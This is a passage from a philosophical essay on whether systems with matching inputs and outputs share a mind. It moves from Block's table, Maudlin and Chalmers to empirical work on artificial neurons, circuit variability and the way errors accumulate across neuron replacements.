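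He thinks that systems that work differently from people can be intelligent. If we met Martians who traded with us, enjoyed our films and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently. He claims only that some processes are too simple to count as intelligent, and he admits that he can't say exactly what intelligent processes have that these lack.

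### Could a table be a mind in another form?

McDermott denies that the table is so obviously mindless. He assumes that some computer program could model a person's mind, leaving aside conscious experience, as much research in cognitive science also assumes. If the program only has to run for an hour, a compiler could turn it into a table by a long series of routine steps, none of which changes any output. Programmers use steps of this kind to make programs faster. A program that multiplies a whole number from 0 to 3 by 3 could go through these versions:

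- Return 3 × x.
- Return x + x + x.
- If x is 0, return 0 + 0 + 0. If x is 1, return 1 + 1 + 1. If x is 2, return 2 + 2 + 2. If x is 3, return 3 + 3 + 3.
- If x is 0, return 0. If x is 1, return 3. If x is 2, return 6. If x is 3, return 9.

The last version is a lookup table. McDermott asks at which step the program that models a mind would stop being intelligent. He finds no plausible answer and concludes that if the original program has beliefs and other mental states, so does the table.

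He thinks that people should ask whether the whole system understands the replies, instead of picturing a clerk who looks them up in a book and asking whether the clerk understands them. Any computer that runs for a limited time can be in only finitely many states, and a tree of possible conversations is a diagram of some of those states and the steps between them. The diagram does not specify how the machine gets from one state to the next, which might involve something very simple or as complicated as a model of Aunt Bertha.

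This last point is good, but the argument from small steps is weaker. Many small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man gradually loses his hair. In the multiplication example, the large change might occur at the last step, when the compiler does all the adding itself and leaves the program none to do. A compiler that filled in a table of conversations would have to work out what the model of Aunt Bertha would say in each one, and it is hard to see how it could do this without going through the model's reasoning. If so, any thinking took place while the compiler was running, and the finished table only records the results.

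McDermott accepts a very similar objection to tables that people write. Suppose a huge team of actors prepares a reply to every possible next remark. The judge is then talking to the actors, after a short delay. McDermott sees no point at which this would stop being true as the actors work further ahead, even if they prepare the whole hour in advance. He therefore disqualifies any table that actors produced. He allows the compiler's table because he regards its steps as mindless, but he doesn't explain how mindless steps could work out all of Aunt Bertha's replies.

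### The case that inputs and outputs are enough

Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system with the same input-output properties as a human brain has the same mind, whatever happens inside it.

His example replaces a person's brain with a computer that runs an enormous Excel workbook. Each sheet has three columns: a code for a possible state of the body's senses, a code for the signals to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the person would always react to the same input in the same way and could never learn anything. Moving between sheets lets the workbook retain the effects of past inputs. Whoever wrote it chose the entries so that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain.

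Pelczar's first argument is about what causes behaviour. We think of beliefs and desires as most directly responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of them. For example, someone might carry an umbrella partly because she believes it will rain. The features of a brain most directly responsible for how a body behaves are the brain's input-output properties, meaning how the neurons that send signals to the body depend on those that receive signals from it. Pelczar concludes that having a belief is a matter of having certain input-output properties.

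He also argues from evolution. Brains evolved to think, much as wings evolved to generate lift. Natural selection selected brains mainly for how they made animals behave, and a brain affects behaviour only through its outputs. The inner wiring mattered because it produced those outputs, and to a lesser extent because some wiring uses less energy or lasts longer. He concludes that thinking is an input-output property.

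An opponent of both arguments can reply that thinking is the process behind the outputs. Pelczar recognises this and asks why the process should matter. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that a lookup machine is static, because everything it could ever do is already written down and its earlier states don't shape its later ones in the right way. Pelczar answers that the earlier states do shape the later ones, because the open sheet depends on which sheets were open before and on what the senses have detected since. Others object that the workbook is absurdly inefficient, and he replies that warm-blooded animals still control their temperature, though they use far more energy to do it than cold-blooded ones.

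These answers are reasonable, but the arguments they defend may still not establish their conclusion. Imagine a device that takes in food, stores it in a sealed bag, and releases nutrients from a separate supply into the blood, in exactly the amounts a gut would have extracted. An animal with this device would be as healthy as one with a gut for as long as the supply lasted. Most people would still say that the device feeds the animal without digesting anything, because digestion depends partly on what happens to the food. Pelczar's arguments work only if thinking differs from digesting in this respect, and his opponents would say that it doesn't.

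He treats conscious experience separately and holds that a law of nature ties it to input-output properties. His main argument for this adapts one that Chalmers used for systems with the same inner organisation, in which a person's brain switches repeatedly between using a natural part and using an artificial copy of it. In Pelczar's version, a workbook replaces the visual part of her brain. If the person's experience of colour changed at each switch, he argues, she would somehow have to keep believing that it hadn't. But he can say that her beliefs stay the same only because he has already concluded that beliefs are input-output properties, so anyone who rejects the first two arguments can reject this one too.

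### Inputs that never arrive

Total equivalence covers every possible input, including those that a component never receives. If a house went ten years without a fire, a working smoke alarm and one with a dead battery would both have stayed silent. Yet only the working alarm protected the house, because only it would have sounded if there had been smoke. Cummins's account of function also distinguishes the two alarms, since he identifies a part's function with a capacity, and a device can have a capacity that it never uses.

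How a component handles an input matters if that input could have occurred, even if it never did. The gap in the function g at x = 1 makes no difference to a program that can only count up from 2. But a house that has never had a fire could still have had one, so the response to fire matters.

The question is harder for someone who thinks a computer could have conscious experience because of the program it runs. The program contains instructions for inputs that never arrive during a particular run, and it isn't obvious whether the machine needs those instructions to have that experience.

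Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, sets out the problem with a simple machine of Turing's. A wheel with three positions clicks round by one position every second unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, it goes through the same steps as an ordinary counter, if one relabels the counter's readings:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel position, brake off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
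| Counter reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Counter reading, relabelled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that practically any physical object can be interpreted as running any program. The object's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, so each new state can be labelled as the next step of the program. On this argument, if going through the right steps were enough for experience, a rock would have experiences.

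Chalmers rejects this conclusion because he requires a system that carries out a computation to support counterfactuals, which means it would also have responded correctly if the inputs had been different. If someone had applied the brake after two seconds, the wheel would have stayed at position 2, but the counter would have gone on to 3. On this view, the counter matches one run of the wheel but doesn't carry out the same computation, and the same is true of Putnam's rock.

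Tim Maudlin had described a difficulty for any such requirement in 1989. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine has an experience because it runs a certain program on a certain input.
2. Someone who knows every step of that run in advance could build a much simpler machine that goes through the same steps for that input and can do nothing else. Maudlin's is made of water troughs and a moving arm, and he calls it Olympia.
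3. Olympia does not run the program, because she would not respond properly to any other input. So running the program can't give her an experience.
4. Now attach copies of the original machine to Olympia, so that one of them takes over if the input ever differs from the expected one. The combined machine responds properly to every input, so it does run the program.
5. When the expected input arrives, none of the copies moves. Everything that happens in the combined machine also happens in Olympia alone.

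So a supporter of this view has to say that Olympia's experience depends on machinery that does nothing during the run. Maudlin found this unbelievable because he thought that whether a system is conscious over some period should depend only on its physical activity in that period. He concluded that consciousness can't be a matter of running a program.

Bishop makes the same point by removing parts instead of adding them. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Its program follows Chalmers's specification, so it has branches for other things that the robot might have seen. An engineer deletes the branches that the program doesn't use while the robot is looking at the red square, one at a time, until only a single chain of steps is left. The robot still behaves the same way, and its program still carries out the same steps. If the robot had a vivid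 experience of red at the start and none at the end, then at some stage deleting unused instructions must have removed some or all of that experience. Bishop finds that implausible. He concludes that if the first robot has experiences, so does the final one, and so does any rock with suitable labels. He takes this as a reason to reject the idea that running a program can produce experience.

Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot, unlike the first one, isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop replies with a case in which the first robot's camera fails, leaving a picture of a red square permanently in the memory that the program reads. The robot would report red whatever was in front of it, yet the program would run exactly as before, so the robot's experience should be the same. But this doesn't fully answer Chalmers. Although the robot is no longer sensitive to the world, its program is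 still sensitive to the memory it reads. If someone put a picture of a blue circle there, the robot would report it, while the clockwork robot would go on reporting a red square.

Both Maudlin and Bishop rely on the idea that unused parts can't affect what is happening now. This is plainly true of some properties, such as the heat a computer gives off during a run, which depends on what the computer does in that run. Other properties depend partly on what a device would do if things were different. Whether a silent alarm is protecting a house, for example, depends partly on whether its battery is charged. Chalmers can say that the unused instructions similarly help to determine which computation the machine is carrying out, without saying that they cause the experience. The dispute is then over whether experience depends only on what the machine does, as heat does, or also on what it would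 do, as protection does, and neither thought experiment settles that.

Block's table and Bishop's clockwork robot fail different requirements. The table responds correctly to every input but does almost no processing. The clockwork robot goes through all the steps of the original program for one input and is useless for any other. Someone who thinks a mind requires the right process and the right responses to inputs it never receives would reject both as minds.

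### Which function?

Suppose a shop replaces the multiplying circuit in its till with a table that lists the price of every quantity of every item it sells. If the table is complete and fast enough, the till works exactly as before. For the shopkeeper, the circuit's function is its effect on the rest of the system. A replacement has the same function in this sense if it matches the original on every input and in everything else that affects the rest of the system, such as speed. Matching on every input is often unnecessary, because some inputs, such as a sale of a thousand tins, may never occur.

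A psychologist who used the same table as a model of how shop assistants multiply would be wrong, even though it gave every answer a careful assistant would give, because she wants to know what procedure they follow. To show that she has the right procedure, she would need further evidence, such as which multiplications take longest or which mistakes people make when tired.

People disagree about which of these cases mental states resemble. On Pelczar's view, beliefs are like the till's totals, so anything with the same outputs for every input has the same beliefs. Block thinks that intelligence also requires a sufficiently rich process, and Chalmers concludes that two systems have the same experience only if they share the same fine-grained organisation. On Block's or Chalmers's view, proving that two components match on every possible input would not be enough to show whether a mind that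 depended on the first would survive its replacement by the second.

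## Could input-output tests show that a device can replace a neuron?

In Chalmers's thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would have. Chalmers assumes that each chip matches its neuron, but a real surgeon would have to find out whether it does.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A neuron is a nerve cell. When other neurons excite it enough, it fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike makes the neuron release chemicals at its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

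Pylyshyn suggested in 1980 that if chips gradually replaced someone's neurons, each with the same input-output function as the original cell, the person would in all likelihood go on speaking as before. Cuda (1985) imagined a similar case in which surgeons remove a man's neurons one by one, and a homunculus (a tiny person who knows a lot of neurophysiology) takes over from each, using a device that can read and change the states of neurons. Cuda was arguing against people like the philosopher John Searle, who think that consciousness is physical but deny that a brain simulator made of water pipes could be conscious.

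Chalmers returns to chips and argues as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that has the same input-output function. The chip detects electrical signals and chemicals, calculates a response, and converts it back into electrical signals and chemicals.
2. The rest of the brain receives what it would have received anyway, so it does what it would have done.
3. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left, and the person's behaviour never changes.
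4. Suppose that the finished silicon brain has no experiences. They must then have vanished at a single step or faded over many.
5. If they vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If they faded, someone halfway through the process would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
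7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon brain probably has experiences as rich as the original's.

Chalmers imagines a person, Joe, who is halfway through having his neurons replaced. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only tepid pink and murky brown. Searle had suggested that such a person might know that something was wrong but be unable to say so, hearing his own voice describe a red object that he could no longer see. Chalmers replies that this realization would be a new belief, and that nothing in a brain whose parts all work as before could correspond to it. Some people with brain damage do insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

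In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff imagines replacing a large chunk of a person's brain at once, such as the left half of the visual cortex, which handles the right half of what she sees. If the replacement changed how things looked, the two halves of a page would look different to her, but she would still treat them as alike because the rest of her brain would be working normally. Zuboff finds this absurd. His gadget has to match the brain only at the boundary of the chunk, so its insides could be organised very differently, even as a lookup table like Block's. The chips in Chalmers's version, by contrast, keep the pattern of connections between neurons.

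### Is such a device possible, and could anyone tell?

Both arguments assume that the device matches what it replaces. Zuboff writes that "we shall just stipulate" this, and Chalmers takes it as given for every chip. Given this match, if the interface is complete and each device starts in the right state, behaviour must stay the same, by the substitution argument from the previous section.

Chalmers considers the objection that silicon could not do a neuron's job, perhaps because no computation can reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this, and says that it would not affect his principle, which is only about systems that share the same organisation and so would not apply to silicon if silicon can't have that organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells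 can be organised in the way consciousness requires. Zuboff thinks his argument would hold even if nothing like his gadget were in any way possible.

These replies preserve the principle but not its most interesting application, which is to conclude that a silicon brain would be conscious. That conclusion requires the device to be possible.

A matching device could exist without anyone being able to identify it, and a patient would need to know that the particular chips she was getting matched her neurons. If one chip in a thousand were perfect and the rest were near-copies, all of them might pass every test the surgeon had time to run. Moore's theorem implies that no finite experiment can rule out a near-copy when the number of states a chip might have has no known limit.

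Asking the patient how she feels would also reveal little. If the chips match her neurons, both sides expect her to report no change, and Chalmers sees no point in carrying out the experiment. In a real operation, her report would test the chips. If she complained that colours had faded, the surgeon would learn that the chips did not match, but if she reported nothing odd, he would learn only that no mismatch had yet affected what she said.

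### What a neuron sends and receives

The strongest case against the stipulation is that a neuron's interface with other cells involves much more than all-or-nothing electrical signals, as Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through cell membranes and can affect nearby cells that share no synapse with the cell that released it. ATP, which cells use to store energy, also carries signals between them. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes influence synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviours, including startle responses. The unit that matters may even be smaller than a neuron, since a single branch can release chemicals locally without affecting the rest of the cell.

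Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking the receptors through which adenosine, a breakdown product of ATP, affects neurons. A chip that received only spikes would not respond to caffeine, anaesthetics, alcohol or fever. A surgeon who tested the chip at the synapses might find a perfect match and discover the difference only when the patient needed another operation and the anaesthetic did not put her to sleep.

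Chalmers allows for some of this. His first chip detects chemicals, and he says that if astrocytes and similar cells turn out to matter, they count as components and the surgeon will replace them too. But in later stages he removes the chemical sensors between neighbouring chips and replaces them with ordinary digital connections, until chemistry matters only at the edges of the brain. By then, nothing in the middle would respond to caffeine unless the designers had given the chips some other way of measuring it.

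The designers could put a full set of chemical sensors in every chip, along with some way of calculating what each chemical would have done. Even if these calculations are possible in principle, Cao doubts that chips small enough to fit inside a skull could do them fast enough to keep up with the body. Simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

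The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta reached a similar conclusion in 2024. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes her view that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", which electronic chips are not. *The Details Might Just Matter*, her summary of part of her book, explains that neurobiological research leaves no clean division between the properties of brain tissue responsible for thinking and those that merely support it. If she is right, the replacement argument would show only that a brain can survive having its neurons replaced by things very like neurons, which few of Chalmers's opponents deny.

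The strength of this objection depends on what "perfect" means. Electronics that copy everything a living cell does are hard to imagine. But *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts artificial hearts as duplicates, even though they don't copy everything heart muscle does, because it requires a duplicate to share only the properties and causal processes that are relevant in a given model. The dispute is then about which chemistry is relevant. Cao herself is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, where fewer properties matter.

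Electronic devices can also respond to some brain chemistry. In 2020 Keene and colleagues connected an organic electronic device directly to living cells that release dopamine, a chemical that many neurons use to signal. The dopamine changed the strength of the artificial connection, much as it can at a natural synapse. The experiment involved only one chemical at one junction, but it shows that electronic devices need not be limited to spikes.

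Objections from biology differ in what they imply about testing. As Pelczar points out, Block thinks biology contributes something to the mind beyond any function, whereas Cao thinks biology is necessary because only biological material can carry out the functions. If Cao is right, any silicon neuron would fail a sufficiently thorough test, but if Block is right, a silicon neuron could pass every possible test and still leave the patient with less experience than before.

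### How closely has anyone matched a single neuron?

In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas presented a chip that responded to an electric current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The chip's voltages were roughly ten times as large as the neuron's, so it would have needed a converter to work in a brain. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* describes chips from 2019 that reproduce rat neurons' ion channels, the passages through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. One type copies neurons from the hippocampus, and another copies neurons that control breathing.

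Researchers usually test such a chip by injecting a current through one electrode and recording the voltage. But a neuron in the cortex receives signals at thousands of synapses, and its response depends on where those synapses are and when each signal arrives.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London took on that harder problem in 2021. They started from a detailed computer model of a large neuron in a rat's cortex, with 1,278 synapses, and fed it random patterns of input. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. They needed a network with five to eight layers to get a good match. When they removed one kind of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the difficulty therefore came from that receptor's chemistry.

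One of the best networks, with seven layers, scored about 0.99 on a standard measure of prediction. This means that, given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it didn't, the network would rate a spike as more likely in the first about 99% of the time. A device with that score could still produce about as many false spikes as true ones. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so wrongly firing in just one of those would be enough.

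The network also did well on kinds of input that differed from those in its training, which is better evidence than a match on similar inputs. But no test could cover every possible input. If each of 1,278 synapses can be active or inactive in each of the last 150 milliseconds, there are 2^191,700 possible patterns. The network was also compared with a computer model rather than a living cell. The model's synapses had fixed strengths, so it could not learn, and it released no nitric oxide. The study shows that a network can imitate the model's electrical behaviour very closely, but it does not show how closely the model imitates a real neuron.

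An electronic neuron has also taken part in a living circuit. In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues reported connecting one to neurons from a lobster's pyloric circuit, which produces a steady rhythm that moves part of the stomach. They joined it to cells whose rhythm was impaired, using an adjustable artificial synapse. With suitable settings, the characteristic rhythm came back.

The rhythm came back both when the electronic neuron's own oscillations were regular and when they were irregular. This is good evidence that a device can do a neuron's job in restoring that circuit's rhythm. It is also evidence that the device can do so without being equivalent to the original cell, because two settings that behave differently cannot both match that cell. A tester who looked only at the rhythm could not have told which setting was closer to the original cell.

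### Circuits that match until conditions change

The same rhythm can come from very different circuits. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit, each with three model cells. They varied the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses between them. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2%, produced rhythms within the range recorded from real lobsters on every measure they used. Some of these versions had synapses many times stronger than the same synapses in others.

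So a device that reproduces a circuit's normal rhythm may work quite differently inside. Later experiments in Marder's laboratory suggest that such differences matter even when the normal rhythm is right. Lamont Tang and colleagues removed the cluster of neurons that contains the pyloric circuit from crabs and changed its temperature. From 7°C to 23°C the rhythm became faster, but the cells kept firing in the same order and at nearly the same points in each cycle, and the circuits from different crabs behaved much alike. Above 23°C the circuits began to differ from one animal to the next. At still higher temperatures the rhythm broke down, and it returned when the circuits cooled.

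Jessica Haley and colleagues found something similar in 2018 when they varied the pH of the fluid around the neurons from 5.5 (fairly acidic) to 10.4 (strongly alkaline). The rhythm generally survived from 6.1 to 8.8, but the pH at which it failed varied a lot between animals. They thought the likely reason was that the animals' circuits had been producing similar rhythms with different internal settings.

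These were all natural circuits that evolution had adapted to do the same job. If even they behave differently from one another under stress, an engineer should expect at least as much divergence from an electronic copy that she has matched to the original only under normal conditions. The copy should therefore be tested at the extremes, but only those the animal might meet. For a person, these would include a high fever, low blood sugar and a general anaesthetic.

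### What a memory prosthesis shows

The closest thing to a replacement for part of a human brain is an experimental device for the hippocampus, which people need in order to form new memories. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues record spikes in one region of the hippocampus and use a mathematical model to predict the spikes that should follow in the next region. They stimulate the second region electrically in the predicted pattern. In 2011 they reported that this restored some memory in rats whose hippocampus they had impaired with a drug. In 2018 they reported a trial in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Stimulation based on models fitted to each patient's recordings improved performance on memory tasks by 35% to 37%.

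Brent Roeder and colleagues published a trial with more mixed results in 2024. They gave 14 patients fixed patterns of stimulation, each meant to help them remember one category of image, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was 37.9%, and the ratio was over four to one.

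These trials don't test whether anything can replace the hippocampus, though the devices may turn out to be useful treatments. The patients' own tissue was still working, and the electrodes reached only a tiny fraction of it. The fixed patterns in the 2024 trial did not depend on what the neurons were doing at the time. The researchers also measured whether patients remembered more, which is what a treatment should achieve, whereas an exact replacement for a failing part would leave memory as it was.

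### Do noisy neurons make exact matching unnecessary?

Brains tolerate a good deal of error. A neuron does not always respond the same way to the same input, and many synapses often fail to pass on a spike. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, reports a reply from Chalmers based on this noise. A neuron's response to an input can fall anywhere within a certain band, so a device only has to respond somewhere within that band, as the neuron itself might have. On this view, a close approximation would support our cognitive capacities as well as the neuron does.

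A replacement surely doesn't have to match the original neuron spike for spike, because the original would fail that test too. But it must do more than stay within the neuron's normal range of variation. Suppose a neuron responds to a touch with 10 spikes on average, give or take 2, and its replacement always responds with 12. The neuron could easily have produced any one of the device's responses. Now suppose that other cells respond to the average of 10,000 such neurons. If the noise in each neuron is independent, it nearly cancels out, and the average is 10, give or take 0.02. If devices replace all 10,000 neurons, the average rises to 12, an error 100 times as large as the noise in the average.

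Like a copy of a language model, the device has to produce each response about as often as the original would. A bias of two spikes would show up within a few dozen touches. A bias of 0.1 spikes would be much harder to find, though it would still be five times the noise in the average of 10,000 touches. A tester would need about 38,000 touches to measure one neuron's average response to within 0.02 spikes with 95% confidence. That would take nearly 11 hours at one touch a second, for a single kind of touch, and the neuron would probably have changed by the end.

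The width of the band also varies with the input. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected currents into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the spikes varied from one trial to the next. When the current fluctuated as natural input does, many spikes recurred at the same time in each trial, to within a millisecond. A tester who used only constant currents would conclude that the neuron was much noisier than it is with natural input, and might pass a device that was far too imprecise.

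For some jobs, even a millisecond is too long a delay. People work out where a sound comes from partly by comparing when it reaches each ear, and they can detect differences of about 10 millionths of a second. If devices on one side of the hearing pathway added a delay of 100 millionths of a second, sounds would seem about 10 degrees off their true direction. If the surgeon then installed equally slow devices on the other side, the delays would cancel, so a person could locate sounds less accurately halfway through the operation than after it.

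Because the brain can survive the loss of some neurons, normal behavior after a replacement doesn't show that the device does the neuron's job. *Replacing Neurons* (2010), a blog post from Boston University, contrasts losing one neuron in area MT of the visual cortex, which nobody would notice, with losing the whole area. In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman with damage to this part of the brain on both sides. She could hardly see movement, and tea pouring from a pot looked frozen to her. If a surgeon had instead replaced the neurons in that area with useless devices one at a time and tested her after each swap, he would have seen no change for a long while because the brain has spare capacity. Similarly, an artificial kidney that doesn't work can go unnoticed while the other kidney does.

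A dead neuron is silent, whereas a faulty device might fire at the wrong times. London and colleagues found in 2010 that triggering one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's cortex led to a total of about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connected to. They concluded that the cortex must be too noisy to rely much on exact patterns of spikes. This supports the view that small errors don't matter there. But it also shows that errors spread, so a device that kept firing at the wrong times would affect other neurons too.

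### Small errors in billions of devices

A surgeon who could accept a certain error in one device could not necessarily accept it in all of them. How fast the errors add up depends on whether they tend to go in the same direction. If a typical error in one device counts as 1, the total is roughly:

| Devices installed | Errors independent, as often too high as too low | Errors all in the same direction |
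|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 86 billion | 293,000 | 86 billion |

For a whole brain, an error shared by all the devices would have to be about 293,000 times smaller per device than an independent error to keep the total the same. Shared errors are also more likely, because devices made to one design tend to share its mistakes, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did. The noise in natural neurons is at least partly independent, so a brain that tolerates it may not tolerate a shared error of the same size.

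Simply adding up errors leaves out how the brain reacts to them. Neurons adjust their sensitivity to keep their activity within a normal range, which might correct some errors, but learning could make others worse. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that a connection between two cultured rat neurons grew stronger if the sending cell repeatedly fired within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if it repeatedly fired within about 20 milliseconds after. If a neuron usually fires 2 milliseconds before the next cell and its replacement is 5 milliseconds late, the replacement fires 3 milliseconds after that cell. When this happens repeatedly, the connection weakens instead of growing stronger, so a delay too small to notice in a single response causes a lasting change in the circuit.

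A device that replaces a neuron has to match how the neuron changes as well as how it responds. Cao suggests counting internal changes among a neuron's outputs, because they affect its responses to later inputs. Godfrey-Smith thinks that learning defeats the argument that small differences don't matter because neurons are noisy anyway. Neurons are always changing as a result of their own activity, so small differences compound over time, which comparing single responses can't reveal. He expects a gradual replacement to change the person's experience "first a little, then a lot".

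One could answer that an untouched brain would also have developed differently if its noise had been different, and nobody would call it damaged. On this view, the altered brain only has to stay within the range of ways the original could have developed. The devices would then need to follow the same learning rules as the neurons, but not end up in the same states. This seems a fair standard, though testing it would take much longer than testing a response, because some important changes build up over months or years.

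Godfrey-Smith is right that imperfect devices weaken the original argument. Since they change behaviour slightly, experience could change slightly too, without anyone being mistaken. But this explains only small changes in experience. If the devices were so good that Joe's behaviour hardly changed, but his experience faded almost to nothing, he would still be badly wrong about what he was experiencing, which Chalmers finds very implausible. For experience to change a lot, the way the brain works would also have to change a lot, and someone would then probably notice the differences.

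### Testing a device in place

Before replacing a neuron, a surgeon would need to know what it does, but removing it to find out would alter it. Cao notes that neurons grown in a dish have unusual combinations of receptors, and neurons in brain slices often oscillate in ways that are rare in a living animal. The W-method also requires returning the system to the same starting state before each test, which isn't possible with a neuron because every test changes it slightly.

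A better test would leave the neuron in the brain. In the experiment where a brain switches between a natural circuit and a silicon copy, Chalmers suggests that the sensors of both could stay attached so that the copy keeps up with everything that happens. A tester could leave the natural circuit in control and compare the two circuits' outputs for as long as she liked. She could test a replacement for a single neuron in the same way, using the inputs the neuron normally receives.

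If a device matched its neuron in all 86.4 million milliseconds of a day, and each millisecond counted as an independent test, the rule of three would put the disagreement rate below about 3.5 per 100 million milliseconds. With 86 billion devices at that limit, about 3,000 would be wrong at any given moment. That would be reassuring, because the brain's own noise is probably far greater. But the noise also means that no device could match its neuron perfectly for a day, since even a second copy of the same neuron would soon disagree with the first. The tester would have to compare how often the device and the neuron produce each response, which takes far more data.

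The comparison would also cover only the inputs that arrive while the natural neuron is in control. Once the device takes over, its outputs affect other neurons, which send signals back, so its mistakes may produce inputs that never occurred during the test. To check for this, the tester would have to switch control to the device and observe the whole person.

By then she would have lost the comparison she wanted. Godfrey-Smith points out that saying a replacement changes nothing means comparing what happens after it with what would have happened without it, and only one of these takes place. She could switch between the chips and her own neurons many times and compare the periods, as researchers do when they test generic drugs. But the researchers wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, and she could not get rid of what she learned while the chips were in control.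 Each period with her own neurons would begin with a brain that the chips had helped to change.
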